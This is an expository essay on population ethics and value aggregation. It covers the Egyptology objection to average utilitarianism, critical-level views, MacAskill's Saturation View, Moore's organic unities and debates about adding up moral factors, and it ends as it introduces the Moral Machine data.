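Suppose the couple's child would have a welfare of 5. The birth raises average welfare if everyone else who ever lives averages 4, and lowers it if they average 6. That group includes the ancient Egyptians, so an average utilitarian would need to know how well they lived before deciding whether to have a child. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984, as Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) recount in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*.

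The dead can also reverse the ranking of two options. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, describe a parent with a disabled child. The parent can spend the family's resources on that child or have a second child and spend them on the second. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid:

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Average if Euclid had 4 | Average if Euclid had −10 |
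|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the first child | 6 | 5 | – | 5 | 0.33 |
| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 |

An average utilitarian should help the first child if Euclid's welfare was above −8 and have a second child if it was below. A total utilitarian can ignore Euclid, because his welfare adds the same amount to both totals. Having the second child is better on this view, by 12 to 11, which many people find wrong. A critical-level utilitarian can also ignore Euclid, and should help the first child if the critical level is above 1.

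One attempt to repair the average view is to average only over people who are connected to each other. The philosopher Grill proposed in 2023 adding up the average welfare of each birth cohort, which makes the Egyptians irrelevant to anybody born today. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the Egyptians would still be relevant to a woman in Mesoamerica at the time, who could not have known that Egypt existed. They also show that the proposal can favour a change that harms everybody. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in one period and a third person with 11 is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the later period and all three are worse off by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

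Tarsney and colleagues don't think that every failure of separability is as bad as the one in the Egyptology objection. Someone who objects to inequality within a community will say that the welfare of a child's future neighbours bears on whether to have the child. That may be wrong, but it isn't absurd in the way that basing the decision on the welfare of ancient Egyptians is.

### The theorem

Requiring full separability avoids the Egyptology objection, because the welfare of ancient Egyptians then cannot affect how we rank options that leave it unchanged. Blackorby and colleagues call this condition *existence independence*. It says that if the same people exist with the same welfare under both options, removing them from both never changes the ranking. They motivate it with a group of humans who settle a distant planet and lose all contact with Earth. When the colonists make a decision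 that cannot affect Earth, they should not need to know how people on Earth are doing, or whether anyone still lives there.

A welfare function can ignore how well off unaffected people are and still fail this condition, because their number may still matter. Suppose the critical level is 0 for the first four people who ever live and 9 for everyone after that. The family's decision then doesn't depend on how happy Euclid was. But if Euclid had a twin, the second child becomes the fifth person instead of the fourth. Her contribution falls from 6 to −3, and helping the first child becomes the better option.

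Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, state what follows from existence independence together with four other conditions:

- only the number of people at each welfare level matters, not who they are;
- if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall;
- the ranking of populations of the same size is continuous;
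- for at least one population, there is a welfare level at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

The only axiologies that meet all five conditions rank populations by

[g(u₁) − g(α)] + [g(u₂) − g(α)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(α)],

where u₁ to uₙ are the welfare levels, g is a continuous increasing function and α is a fixed critical level. This is the *critical-level generalized utilitarian* family. It includes total utilitarianism (g leaves welfare unchanged and α is 0), critical-level utilitarianism (g leaves welfare unchanged and α can be any number) and prioritarianism (g flattens as welfare rises).

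For populations of the same size, existence independence implies ordinary separability, so the Debreu–Gorman theorem gives a sum. The function g is the same for everyone because it does not matter who is who. To compare populations of different sizes, we start with the one population known to have a critical level, α. Adding a person at α makes this population neither better nor worse. Since the addition does not affect the existing members, existence independence lets us replace them with any other population, so α is the critical level for every population. We can therefore compare three people with five by adding two people at α to the three and then comparing the two groups of five.

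Every member of the family has an unwelcome implication. If α is 0, the *Repugnant Conclusion* follows: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Under total utilitarianism, for example, ten people at 100 are worse than 100,001 people at 0.01. If α is positive, the *Sadistic Conclusion* follows: some populations of bad lives are better than some populations of good ones. With a critical level of 30, one person at −30 counts for −60 and four people at 10 count for −80, so the one bad life is better. Blackorby and colleagues find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable and defend a positive critical level. Others find the Sadistic Conclusion worse, and this is the main reason non-separable views still have defenders.

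### When the unaffected are numerous

The choice between separable and non-separable views may matter less in practice than it seems. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many non-additive axiologies have the same implications as additive ones when the population unaffected by a decision is large enough.

For average utilitarianism the proof is short. Suppose that N people with average welfare c exist whatever we do, and that an option adds n people with average welfare x. The average is then

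(Nc + nx) / (N + n) = c + n(x − c) / (N + n).

The numerator n(x − c) is the value of the new people under critical-level utilitarianism with critical level c. If N is much larger than the number of people any option adds, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator largely determines how the options rank.

For example, compare adding ten people at welfare level 1.5 with adding two people at level 3. If nobody else exists, the averages are 1.5 and 3, so adding the two gives the higher average. Now suppose 1,000 people at level 1 already exist. Adding the ten gives an average of 1,015/1,010 = 1.00495, and adding the two gives 1,006/1,002 = 1.00399, so adding the ten now gives the higher average. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 1 also ranks adding the ten higher, since the ten contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the two contribute 2 × 2 = 4.

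A thousand people is far more than this example needs. Write K for the critical-level value of an option and suppose that option A has the higher one. Tarsney and Thomas show that the average utilitarian also prefers A as soon as

N > (n_A K_B − n_B K_A) / (K_A − K_B).

Here that is (10 × 4 − 2 × 5)/(5 − 4) = 30. With exactly 30 unaffected people the options tie at 1.125, and with 31 the ten win. The threshold depends heavily on how well off the unaffected people are:

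| Average welfare of the unaffected | Value of ten at 1.5 | Value of two at 3 | The ten win if the unaffected number more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 3.8 | 150 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 | never |
| 2 | −5 | 2 | never |

The result therefore does not answer the Egyptology objection. As the unaffected population grows, its size stops mattering, but its average welfare becomes the critical level. An average utilitarian still has to know how well off the Egyptians were before treating each person's welfare as a term in a sum. No single population size is large enough for every decision, since the required size grows with the number of people a choice would add and is larger when the two options are close in value.

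Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other views. Variable value views, which resemble total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones, also converge to a critical-level view. Several egalitarian views converge to prioritarian ones. For instance, suppose inequality lowers a population's value in proportion to the average welfare gap between its members. In the limit, a new person's contribution then depends on her own welfare and its average distance from the welfare of the unaffected. If the distribution of welfare among the unaffected is fixed, her contribution is a function of her welfare alone.

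The exception is a rule that gives the k-th worst-off person the weight βᵏ, where β is between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.99 and some people at welfare level 100 exist either way. If there are few of them, adding one person at 98 and another at 1,000 is better than adding two people at 99. Once there are about 1,135 of them, adding two people at 99 is better, because so many people rank below the person at 1,000 that her weight is close to zero. In the limit, the worse-off have absolute priority. This limiting view is still separable, although no sum of real numbers can represent it.

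### How many there are, and how well off

About 10¹⁰ people are alive today and about 10¹¹ have ever lived. If animals count, the unaffected population is much larger. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

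This is almost certainly enough for choices that affect only people alive now and in the near future. The question is harder to settle for a catastrophe that would prevent all future generations, because humanity could produce another 10¹⁷ people just by keeping its present size until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to make such a catastrophe less likely. They assume a present welfare of 1, a future welfare of 2, an average welfare of 0 among the unaffected and a 50 per cent risk. By their figures, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth about 2 per cent of present welfare under critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 0 (total utilitarianism). Under average utilitarianism it is worth the same if 10²⁰ others exist, 0.0004 per cent if 10¹³ do, and 0.0000002 per cent if nobody else does.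 So average utilitarians should care about humanity's survival roughly as much as total utilitarians do if they count every fish, but far less if they count only humans.

One might count animals for less than people. Tarsney and Thomas reply that weighting each mammal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons would still leave a total of about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. This reply is good for everyday decisions but, as the figures just given show, not for decisions about the whole future.

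Average utilitarians could also ignore the past and average only over people whom their choices might still affect, but this leads to pointless conflicts. Suppose Ann can add one person at welfare 0 who lives now or one person at −1 who lives later. Bob, who chooses after her, can add three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann adds the person at 0, that life is over when Bob chooses, so he ignores it and adds the one person at 6. If she adds the person at −1, Bob has to count that life, so he adds the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann foresees this and adds the person at −1, because her average is then 3.5 instead of 3. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

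We can do little more than speculate about the average welfare of the unaffected. If most of them are small animals that die young, the average is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it is negative, average utilitarians should welcome new lives that are not worth living, as long as those lives are less bad than the average. If most of the unaffected belong to advanced alien civilizations, the average could be anything.

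Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions when it compares whole populations, which is much of its appeal. But it has close analogues of both when it compares additions to an existing population. For any number of excellent lives, adding enough lives barely worth living instead is better if the existing population averages zero and is large enough. If the existing average is high, adding a bad life can be better than adding good ones. For example, if ten people have welfare 10, adding one person at −1 gives an average of 9, while adding two people at 1 gives 8.5. An additive view with a fixed critical level has only one of these two problems.

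### The Saturation View

Similarity may make one life relevant to the value of another, if neither living at the same time nor merely existing does. The philosopher William MacAskill, who developed this idea with Tarsney, set it out in *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft for the research organisation Forethought.

MacAskill starts by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, people lead very different lives, all excellent, though some are slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Many people think Variety is better, but two of the theorem's conditions imply the opposite. The first is that a change is an improvement if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, so raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would make that world better. The second is that only welfare levels matter,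 so the improved world is exactly as good as Homogeneity, which has the same welfare levels. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety. To avoid this conclusion, the Saturation View has to give up more than separability, and it lets the value of a world depend on what its experiences are like as well as on how good they are.

The view places all possible kinds of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each experience adds its welfare to its own region of the map and, to a lesser extent, to nearby regions. A function that rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling then converts the welfare in each region into value. The value of the world is the sum of these values. Bad experiences go through the same procedure but count negatively.

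A simple version values x units of welfare in a region at x/(1 + x) and ignores the effect on nearby regions. Two units in one region are worth 2/3, while one unit in each of two regions is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The interaction between two units, as defined in the opening section, is therefore 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/3 if they share a region and zero if they do not.

Separability therefore fails only locally. Suppose we can add either one unit to a red region or half a unit to a blue one:

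| What exists anyway | Gain from one unit of red | Gain from half a unit of blue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two units of red | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Two units of green | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Unaffected experiences reverse the ranking if they resemble those in one of the options, and otherwise make no difference. The Egyptians would affect whether to have a child only if a great many of them had experiences very like the child's. MacAskill suggests that each experience affects a tiny part of the map, and that value rises almost in proportion to welfare until a region is nearly full. If x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10) replaces x/(1 + x), value is still proportional to welfare to within about one part in 10,000 when a region is half full. For populations of ordinary size, the view would then be almost indistinguishable from total utilitarianism.

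At the other extreme, the Saturation View becomes additive again, for much the same reason as the average view does. If a region already holds a large amount I, adding a small amount x is worth roughly x/(1 + I)². The Saturation View then amounts to a sum of welfare that gives rare kinds of experience more weight than common ones.

It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely positive experiences can fill only a small part of the map, so no number of them can match the value of a rich world. MacAskill gives some independent support for this assumption, for example that creative insight doesn't come in a barely pleasant form. But the draft also allows the map to be drawn to give plausible verdicts. This raises the problem with redescription again, because similarity cannot explain the verdicts if the verdicts determine which experiences count as similar.

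### Objections to the Saturation View

In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026), MacAskill responds to Elliott Thornley's objection that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off, so it is unclear for whom it is an improvement. MacAskill answers that anyone who thinks art or nature has value of its own also accepts changes that benefit nobody. He adds that most people would not want to spend a very long life repeating their single best moment, even if they never got bored, and that from an impartial point of view the boundaries between lives should matter less than we think. The comparison with a single life is helpful, but it persuades only those willing to treat humanity as something like one person, because somebody who has a worse life for the sake of variety does not get to enjoy the other lives.

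A commenter on the replies suggests that there may be no need to give up separability. If good relationships are part of welfare, and a relationship with one's own clone is worth less, the people in Homogeneity are less well off than described. This would rule out a world of identical individuals, but not one of identical planets, each with a varied population, a prospect the commenter finds much less troubling.

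Another reader, worried about inequality, asked whether a spare resource should go towards creating a tycoon in a world full of people with moderately good lives and no tycoons. MacAskill concedes that it might, but only if the tycoon's experiences are of a different type, and being better off does not by itself make them so. If variety stays the same, more inequality is never an improvement.

The strongest argument against the view, even according to the draft, concerns suffering. If bad experiences also count for less and less, more suffering hardly matters once there is enough of the same kind. With x/(1 + x), one unit of suffering lowers total value by 0.5 in an empty region, but by only about 0.0001 in a region that already holds 99 units. Creating that extra unit along with 0.001 units of a new kind of pleasure would then be an improvement, even though the suffering is just as bad for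 the victim as if nobody had suffered before.

MacAskill replies that the alternatives are no better. If suffering adds up without limit while happiness does not, a minuscule chance of enough very mild suffering can outweigh any amount of bliss. And if we maximize expected value, any view that limits how bad the world can get will sometimes recommend a gamble that adds a trillion suffering lives if the world is already terrible and one barely good life if it is empty. Forethought's draft also points out that such cases require astronomical numbers of near-copies, about which intuitions may be unreliable. But the Repugnant Conclusion requires astronomical numbers too, and avoiding it is one of the main reasons for adopting the Saturation View. Defenders of the view therefore can't use intuitions about huge populations against total utilitarianism while dismissing them as objections to their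 own view.

The same commenter raises the possibility that the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every kind of experience infinitely often. Every region of the map would then be full, and nothing anyone did could add value. The draft says we could accept this result or measure welfare with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life still adds an infinitesimal amount. MacAskill leans towards the second option. Forethought presents these infinitesimals as a way to break ties between worlds of equal value. Every decision in a full universe would be such a tie, but Forethought admits that infinitesimals do not always give a determinate ranking.

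## Wholes that differ in value from the sum of their parts

On the Saturation View, a good experience adds less to a world that already contains many like it. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) held more generally that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole organic if the two differ. His claim is about intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake and not because of its effects. It concerns how good the world is, not how well off anybody is, so the parts no longer have to be people or their welfare.

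### Moore's principle

Moore's main example is the awareness of beauty. A beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness by itself also seems to have little value, since being aware of dull things is worth almost nothing. But being aware of something beautiful is very valuable. If the object is worth 1, the awareness 1 and the two together 20, adding up the parts misses nine tenths of the value. Similarly, two bad things can form a whole much worse than their sum. Moore also thought it possible, though less certain, that adding something bad could make a good whole better.

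Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, writes that earlier ethicists mostly overlooked the subject, with Franz Brentano the main exception. Idealist philosophers such as F. H. Bradley had also accepted that wholes can differ in value from the sum of their parts, but they thought that the parts lose their separate values in the whole, so nobody could calculate its value from theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore's contribution was to keep the principle and allow the calculation.

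Moore could do so by insisting that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. The awareness is still worth 1 when its object is beautiful. Inferring that the awareness must be very valuable because the whole is would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because together they are two. If the parts are worth a and b and their combination adds c, the whole is worth a + b + c. In *The Ideal*, the book's last chapter, Moore calls c the value of the thing "as a whole" and a + b + c its value "on the whole".

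Moore proposed judging a thing's intrinsic value by imagining that it existed entirely alone. This *isolation test* is meant to expose two mistakes. One is to think that something is good in itself because we can't do without it. Money, for example, would be worthless if nothing else existed. The other is to assume that if one part of a whole is worthless alone, the rest must hold all the value. Henry Sidgwick had argued that pleasure is the only good because nothing is valuable without it. Moore replied that pleasure may be necessary for value without being the source of all of it. An amount of pleasure imagined alone seems much less valuable than some enjoyments that contain the same amount.

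Nobody could carry out the test literally, because a person's pleasure can't exist without the person. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman (2015) therefore follows the philosopher Noah Lemos in replacing it with a test of attention, in which we think about a state just as described and ignore its surroundings.

### Pleasure at another's suffering

Suppose Mary is in pain and John enjoys it. John's pleasure would be worth 5 alone, Mary's pain is worth −10, and the whole is worth −20. The two parts add up to only −5. The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes two ways of accounting for the missing −15:

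| | Moore's reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| John's pleasure | 5 | −10 |
| Mary's pain | −10 | −10 |
| Added by the combination | −15 | 0 |
| Whole | −20 | −20 |

On Moore's reading, the pleasure is still worth 5 and the combination adds −15. On the conditional reading, the pleasure would be worth 5 if John were enjoying something innocent, but it is worth −10 because he is enjoying Mary's pain. The value of the whole is then again the sum of the values of its parts.

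If John were laughing at a joke while Mary suffered in another town, the total would be −5, because the other −15 depends on his pleasure being about her pain.

*The Ideal* gives two good reasons to think that we condemn more in such cases than Mary's pain. With her pain held fixed, the situation gets worse as John's delight grows, and cruelty is just as odious if the pain is imaginary. The first reason means that the extra value cannot be a fixed penalty for malice. Suppose John's pleasure would be worth 8 alone instead of 5, and the whole is now worth −26. The combination then has to add −24, so its contribution grows faster than the pleasure does. The second reason means that the organic unity must consist of John's pleasure and his thought of Mary's pain, not of two people's experiences. If Mary is not suffering, her −10 disappears, but John's enjoyment is still worth −10.

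### What is at stake between the readings

The two readings can always give a whole the same total value, because any value that Moore's reading assigns to the combination can be assigned to one of the parts instead. Judging how good a whole is therefore can't show which reading is right. The readings do imply that we should take different attitudes to the parts.

Deserved punishment favours Moore's reading over the conditional one. Suppose a person's wickedness is worth −10, that person's pain −8, and the two together −6, so that, as *The Ideal* describes, two evils are less bad together than either would be alone. On Moore's reading, the pain is still worth −8 and the combination adds 12, while on the conditional reading the pain becomes good and is worth 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, if the conditional reading were correct, the right response to the pain would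 be simple joy, but a better response mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with sorrow at the pain.

Malicious pleasure favours the conditional reading. If John's pleasure is still worth 5 when he enjoys Mary's pain, then part of what happens is something to be glad about. Zimmerman thinks there is nothing to be glad about, and most people would probably agree.

Someone could use Moore's reading for punishment and the conditional one for malice, but accepting the conditional reading in even one case means giving up Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* notes, the isolation test also becomes unreliable, because what is good in isolation may not be good in other conditions.

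### Dancy's holism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy accepts these drawbacks. He argues in *Are there organic unities?* (2003) that even intrinsic value can vary with context, a view known as *holism about value*. (Hurka uses "holistic" differently, to describe Moore's reading.) Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, explains the disagreement by separating two assumptions. The first, which Moore rejects, is that a whole's value is the sum of its parts' values. The second, which Dancy rejects, is that each part has the same value in every whole. Cases like John's show that they can't both be true.

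Dancy argues for holism by appealing to a link between values and reasons. Moore grants that a thing can be far more desirable in some surroundings than in others although its value is the same in both. This suggests a difficulty, because if he is right, how much reason we have to want a thing does not depend only on its value. Brown appeals to the same link to defend Moore, arguing that constant values preserve it and that letting values vary multiplies them needlessly. A follower of Moore can say that our extra reason to want the part is really a reason to want the whole, which seems enough to restore the link.

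Holists also have to explain which part changes. Brown asks why John's pleasure should become bad because its object is pain, rather than Mary's pain becoming worse because somebody enjoys it. If the pleasure stays at 5 and the pain falls to −25, the total is still −20, and infinitely many other splits give the same total. Moore doesn't have to choose, since he assigns the −15 to the combination. Holists do have an answer for malicious pleasure, at least. If cruelty is just as bad when the pain is imaginary, the change can't be in the value of a pain that doesn't exist.

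### Sceptics and defenders

Other philosophers deny that John's enjoyment is an organic unity. Some look for an overlooked part. For example, if "John is having an inappropriate emotion" is one of the parts and is worth −15, the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. The relation between the parts might also count as a part. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected that the presence of certain elements together can't fairly count as another element. Zimmerman thinks this objection is reasonable for physical objects but less clearly so for states of affairs, whose parts might include instances of relations.

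Zimmerman prefers to say instead that the state "John is pleased" is not good, bad or even neutral, because the description leaves out too much for the state to have a value. He calls such states *evaluatively inadequate*. When we imagine the pleasure alone and judge it good, we are thinking of a different state, in which John is *just* pleased, neither appropriately nor inappropriately. That state may be worth 5, but it isn't part of malicious pleasure, so its value isn't included in the sum.

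This answer needs a rule about which states to count. Suppose John enjoys Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. "John enjoys Mary's pain" is worth −10, and so is "John enjoys Mary's pain while sitting". Both are parts of the full state, which is also worth −10, but their values add up to −20. To avoid counting the same evil twice, Zimmerman adds up only *basic* values. A state has basic value if it has value but none of its parts does.

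Lemos objects that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being in pain, which suggests that both states have value. Zimmerman replies that nobody is ever merely pleased or merely in pain. In his view, there is always a fuller state, with a definite intensity and perhaps an object, and we prefer one to the other because of these fuller states. Lemos also objects that Zimmerman misapplies the test of attention, which requires us to ignore a state's surroundings. If we deny that "John is pleased" has value because the pleasure might turn out to be malicious, we have not ignored them. Zimmerman replies that mentioning the possible surroundings only clarifies which state we are to consider. *A Defense of Organic Unities* (Lemos 2015) defends Moore against Zimmerman's proposal, holism, and the charge that Moore's position is incoherent.

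Zimmerman's proposal is convincing for a description as thin as "John is pleased", but less so for a feeling with a definite length and intensity. Zimmerman concedes as much in the case of compassion. Suppose Mary's pain distresses Jane. Jane's distress is bad, but many people think her compassion is good. If they are right, and compassion is not an organic unity, some other part of it must outweigh the distress. Zimmerman suggests "Jane is having an appropriate emotion", but doesn't argue that its value makes the parts add up to the value of the whole, and says only that there is no good reason to deny it.

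Appropriateness is a better candidate than it sounds, because Moore's own principles supply a definition:

| | Good object | Bad object |
|---|---|---|
| Loving it | Good | Bad |
| Hating it | Bad | Good |

Which attitude is better depends on the object. As with the two dinners in the opening section, no change of scale can therefore turn the table into a sum of one term for the attitude and one for the object. But a single feature, whether the attitude fits the object, reproduces the whole table, and anyone who knows which objects are good can check it without ranking the wholes. Ross's complaint still partly applies, because fit can't exist without an attitude and an object, so we can't imagine it alone and ask what it is worth. Calling fit a part then differs little from saying, with Moore, that the combination has a value of its own.

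### Carlson on measurement

All these examples add and subtract values as if they were lengths. Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde* ("Organic wholes and contextualism about final value"), argues that this undermines Moore's definition. Lengths add up because there is a scale on which every combination gets the sum of its parts' numbers. If value has such a scale, Moore's definition makes the claim that organic unities exist false. If it doesn't, the definition makes the claim meaningless, because whether a whole equals the sum of its parts can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, one set of numbers might assign 3 and 2 to two parts and 5 to the whole, while another that reflects the same facts equally well assigns them 4, 3 and 5.

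Carlson suggests instead defining an organic unity as a whole that violates *monotonicity*, the condition that adding the same thing to both of two options never changes which is better. This is in effect separability. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, looking at a painting may be slightly better than listening to a piece of music, but for someone who will also look at an exact copy of the painting, listening to the music is the better addition.

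Carlson argues that the conditional reading doesn't make value measurable, even though the parts add up again on that reading. Suppose Ada and Bo are equally capable of a crime, one of them commits it, and the state punishes Bo. The outcome is better if Bo is guilty. To preserve monotonicity, a defender of the conditional reading has to say that Bo's crime is less bad than Ada's would have been, just because the state punishes Bo. It is more natural to say that the crimes are equally bad and the *punishment* is less bad when it falls on the guilty person, but this violates monotonicity. In Chisholm's example, the music might gain value or the second painting might lose it, and the only reason to prefer the first description is that it preserves monotonicity. These are good arguments against adopting holism for the sake of measurement, but they don't refute holism.

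Moore's claim may not need a scale like that of length. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* argues that we should measure intrinsic value by comparing differences, which it contrasts with the way we measure length. If differences are comparable, we can restate the claim as one about interactions. A pleasure might improve matters by 5 if its object is innocent and make them worse by 10 if its object is Mary's pain. Moving the zero can change whether a whole equals the sum of its parts, but it doesn't change this gap of 15. Changing the unit rescales the gap but can't make it disappear.

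Organic unities thus rule out adding up value over some lists of parts, but not necessarily over every list. Carlson mentions a proposal by the philosopher Sven Danielsson that allows both violations of monotonicity and additive measurement while keeping a thing's value the same in every context.

### Choosing different parts

In John's case, we can easily find a suitable list by replacing "John's pleasure" with "John's enjoyment of Mary's pain" and keeping "Mary's pain". Each item is worth −10, and they add up to −20. Unlike the one with binary digits, this redescription is not empty, because we can find out what John is enjoying without knowing how bad it is. It also does well by a standard in *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020), which argues that additivity is a significant claim only if parts and wholes can exist independently. John can enjoy a pain he only imagines,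 and Mary can suffer without his knowing.

But redescription makes the list of values longer. With five attitudes and twenty objects, adding the values of attitudes and objects requires 25 values, while valuing every pairing separately requires 100. We can still add up values, but we can no longer work out what pleasure at pain is worth from the separate values of pleasure and pain, an inference Moore warned against. Sums were attractive because they allowed such inferences. A general rule about which attitudes fit which objects can shorten the list again, but people have to judge at least some of the wholes to know that the rule is right.

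Zimmerman doubts that much depends on whether organic unities exist, since both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are. One exception is the religious argument that suffering is necessary in the best possible world. Moore accepted that an evil could in principle be an essential part of the greatest good, but saw no reason to think that any actual evil is. On this view, compassion for real suffering has value, but never enough to make up for the suffering.

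The sum does not determine how finely to describe its parts. The possible views range from every state having value, however little its description includes, to only the entire world having value, in which case the sum has a single term. Zimmerman suspects that the truth lies in between, but doubts that anyone will ever identify the states with basic value and measure them with much precision.

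## Adding up moral factors in the Moral Machine data

People deliberating about an act often list the reasons for and against it and ask which side weighs more. Taken literally, this makes the act's moral status a sum with one term per factor, such as the harm it does, the promise it keeps or the intention behind it. The parts being added here are features of an act, and philosophers usually measure their weights by comparing cases.

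### Contrast arguments

In a *contrast argument*, someone compares two cases that differ in only one factor and infers how much that factor matters in general. In the best-known example, from 1975, the philosopher James Rachels describes two men who each set out to drown a cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already drowning and does nothing. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concludes that killing is never in itself worse than letting die, so if typical killings are worse, some other factor must explain it.

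The philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) objects to this inference in *The additive fallacy*. The inference depends on the assumption that a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. Kagan traces this to a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors, with no interactions between them.

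The assumption seems false in cases of self-defence. Suppose a murderer is chasing you towards a hidden pit. Pushing him in would kill him, and not warning him would let him die, but many people think both are equally permissible. If he were an innocent passer-by, pushing him would be much worse than not warning him. With made-up numbers, pushing the passer-by might be worth −10 and not warning him −4, while both might be worth 0 for the murderer. The difference between killing and letting die is then 6 in one case and 0 in the other, so a philosopher who tested only one case would get the general rule wrong.

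Kagan also asks why factors should add rather than multiply. Multiplication can explain the pit case, because self-defence can multiply the wrongness of both acts by zero. If every multiplier were above zero, though, a factor that mattered anywhere would matter everywhere, and Rachels's inference would hold without addition. The inference requires only that no factor ever cancels another, whereas an argument about *how much* killing matters requires addition.

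Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, cites pairs of cases in which, unlike in Rachels's, killing does seem worse than letting die, and infers that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken. That follows only if the moral difference between killing and letting die has to be the same in every pair. If the factors interact, each intuition can be right about its own pair.

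### Whether the sum is to blame

Brown agrees that contrast arguments fail, but thinks additivity gets the blame unfairly. Consider a view inspired by Kant on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

A contrast argument against this view would be that happiness adds 2 in the first row, so it must also add 2 in the second. This follows if the value of "virtuous and happy" is the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "happy". But adding values this way is absurd as a general rule for combining propositions, because it counts twice whatever the propositions have in common. For example, "happy and happy" means the same as "happy", so the value of happiness would have to equal twice itself, which makes it zero.

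Brown avoids the double counting by using four denials as the parts, each ruling out one cell of the table. Brown's formula assigns −2 to "not both virtuous and happy", 0 to "not both virtuous and unhappy", 2 to "not both vicious and unhappy" and 4 to "not both vicious and happy". For a virtuous and happy person, the last three are true, and their values add up to 6, as in the table. The sums for the other three cells also match the table.

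Such a sum can fit any table, like the redescription with binary digits in the opening section, so we can't use it to infer anything about the second row from the first. Brown's correction therefore doesn't answer Kagan's objection. A contrast argument works only if the particular factors it varies don't interact with the rest of the case, and someone has to argue that they don't.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling argues against adding up factors by examining the verdicts this produces. Suppose each factor xᵢ is 1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and you ought to act if the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is high enough. In some cases you need both factors. For example, if you know only that a secret agent will wear a grey trenchcoat and a certain badge, you should believe that the woman in the corner is the agent only if she has both. Other cases require just one factor, as when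 you should enter a shop if it sells either of the two things left on your list.

When just one factor obtains, the sum is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁. If the threshold is zero, both sums must fall short of it in the first kind of case and reach it in the second. Each sum is the negative of the other, so both must be exactly zero. The verdict then depends on whether zero counts as reaching the threshold, and no single rule about this gives the right verdict in both kinds of case.

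Moving the threshold would solve the problem. With both weights at 1, the possible sums are 2, 0 and −2, so a threshold of 1 requires both factors and a threshold of −1 requires only one. Keeling replies that whatever moves the threshold would help to determine what we ought to do without being one of the reasons we weigh. A witness needs to have seen both defendants enter a bank if the question is about both, but only one if it is about either, although the two facts are the same in each case. This is a good objection to the idea that the weights of reasons alone determine what we ought to do, but it is not evidence of an interaction, because the terms of the sum stay the same.

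In Keeling's example, a bomb explodes if exactly one of two switches is flipped, so we should panic if one villain reaches a switch but not if both do. No weighted sum of the two factors fits this pattern, whatever the threshold. Keeling grants that a defender of the sum can redescribe the case, since our reason to panic is the explosion, not the switches.

### Averages over millions of dilemmas

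Whether people's moral *judgments* are additive is an empirical question, and the largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. Visitors choose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes will kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

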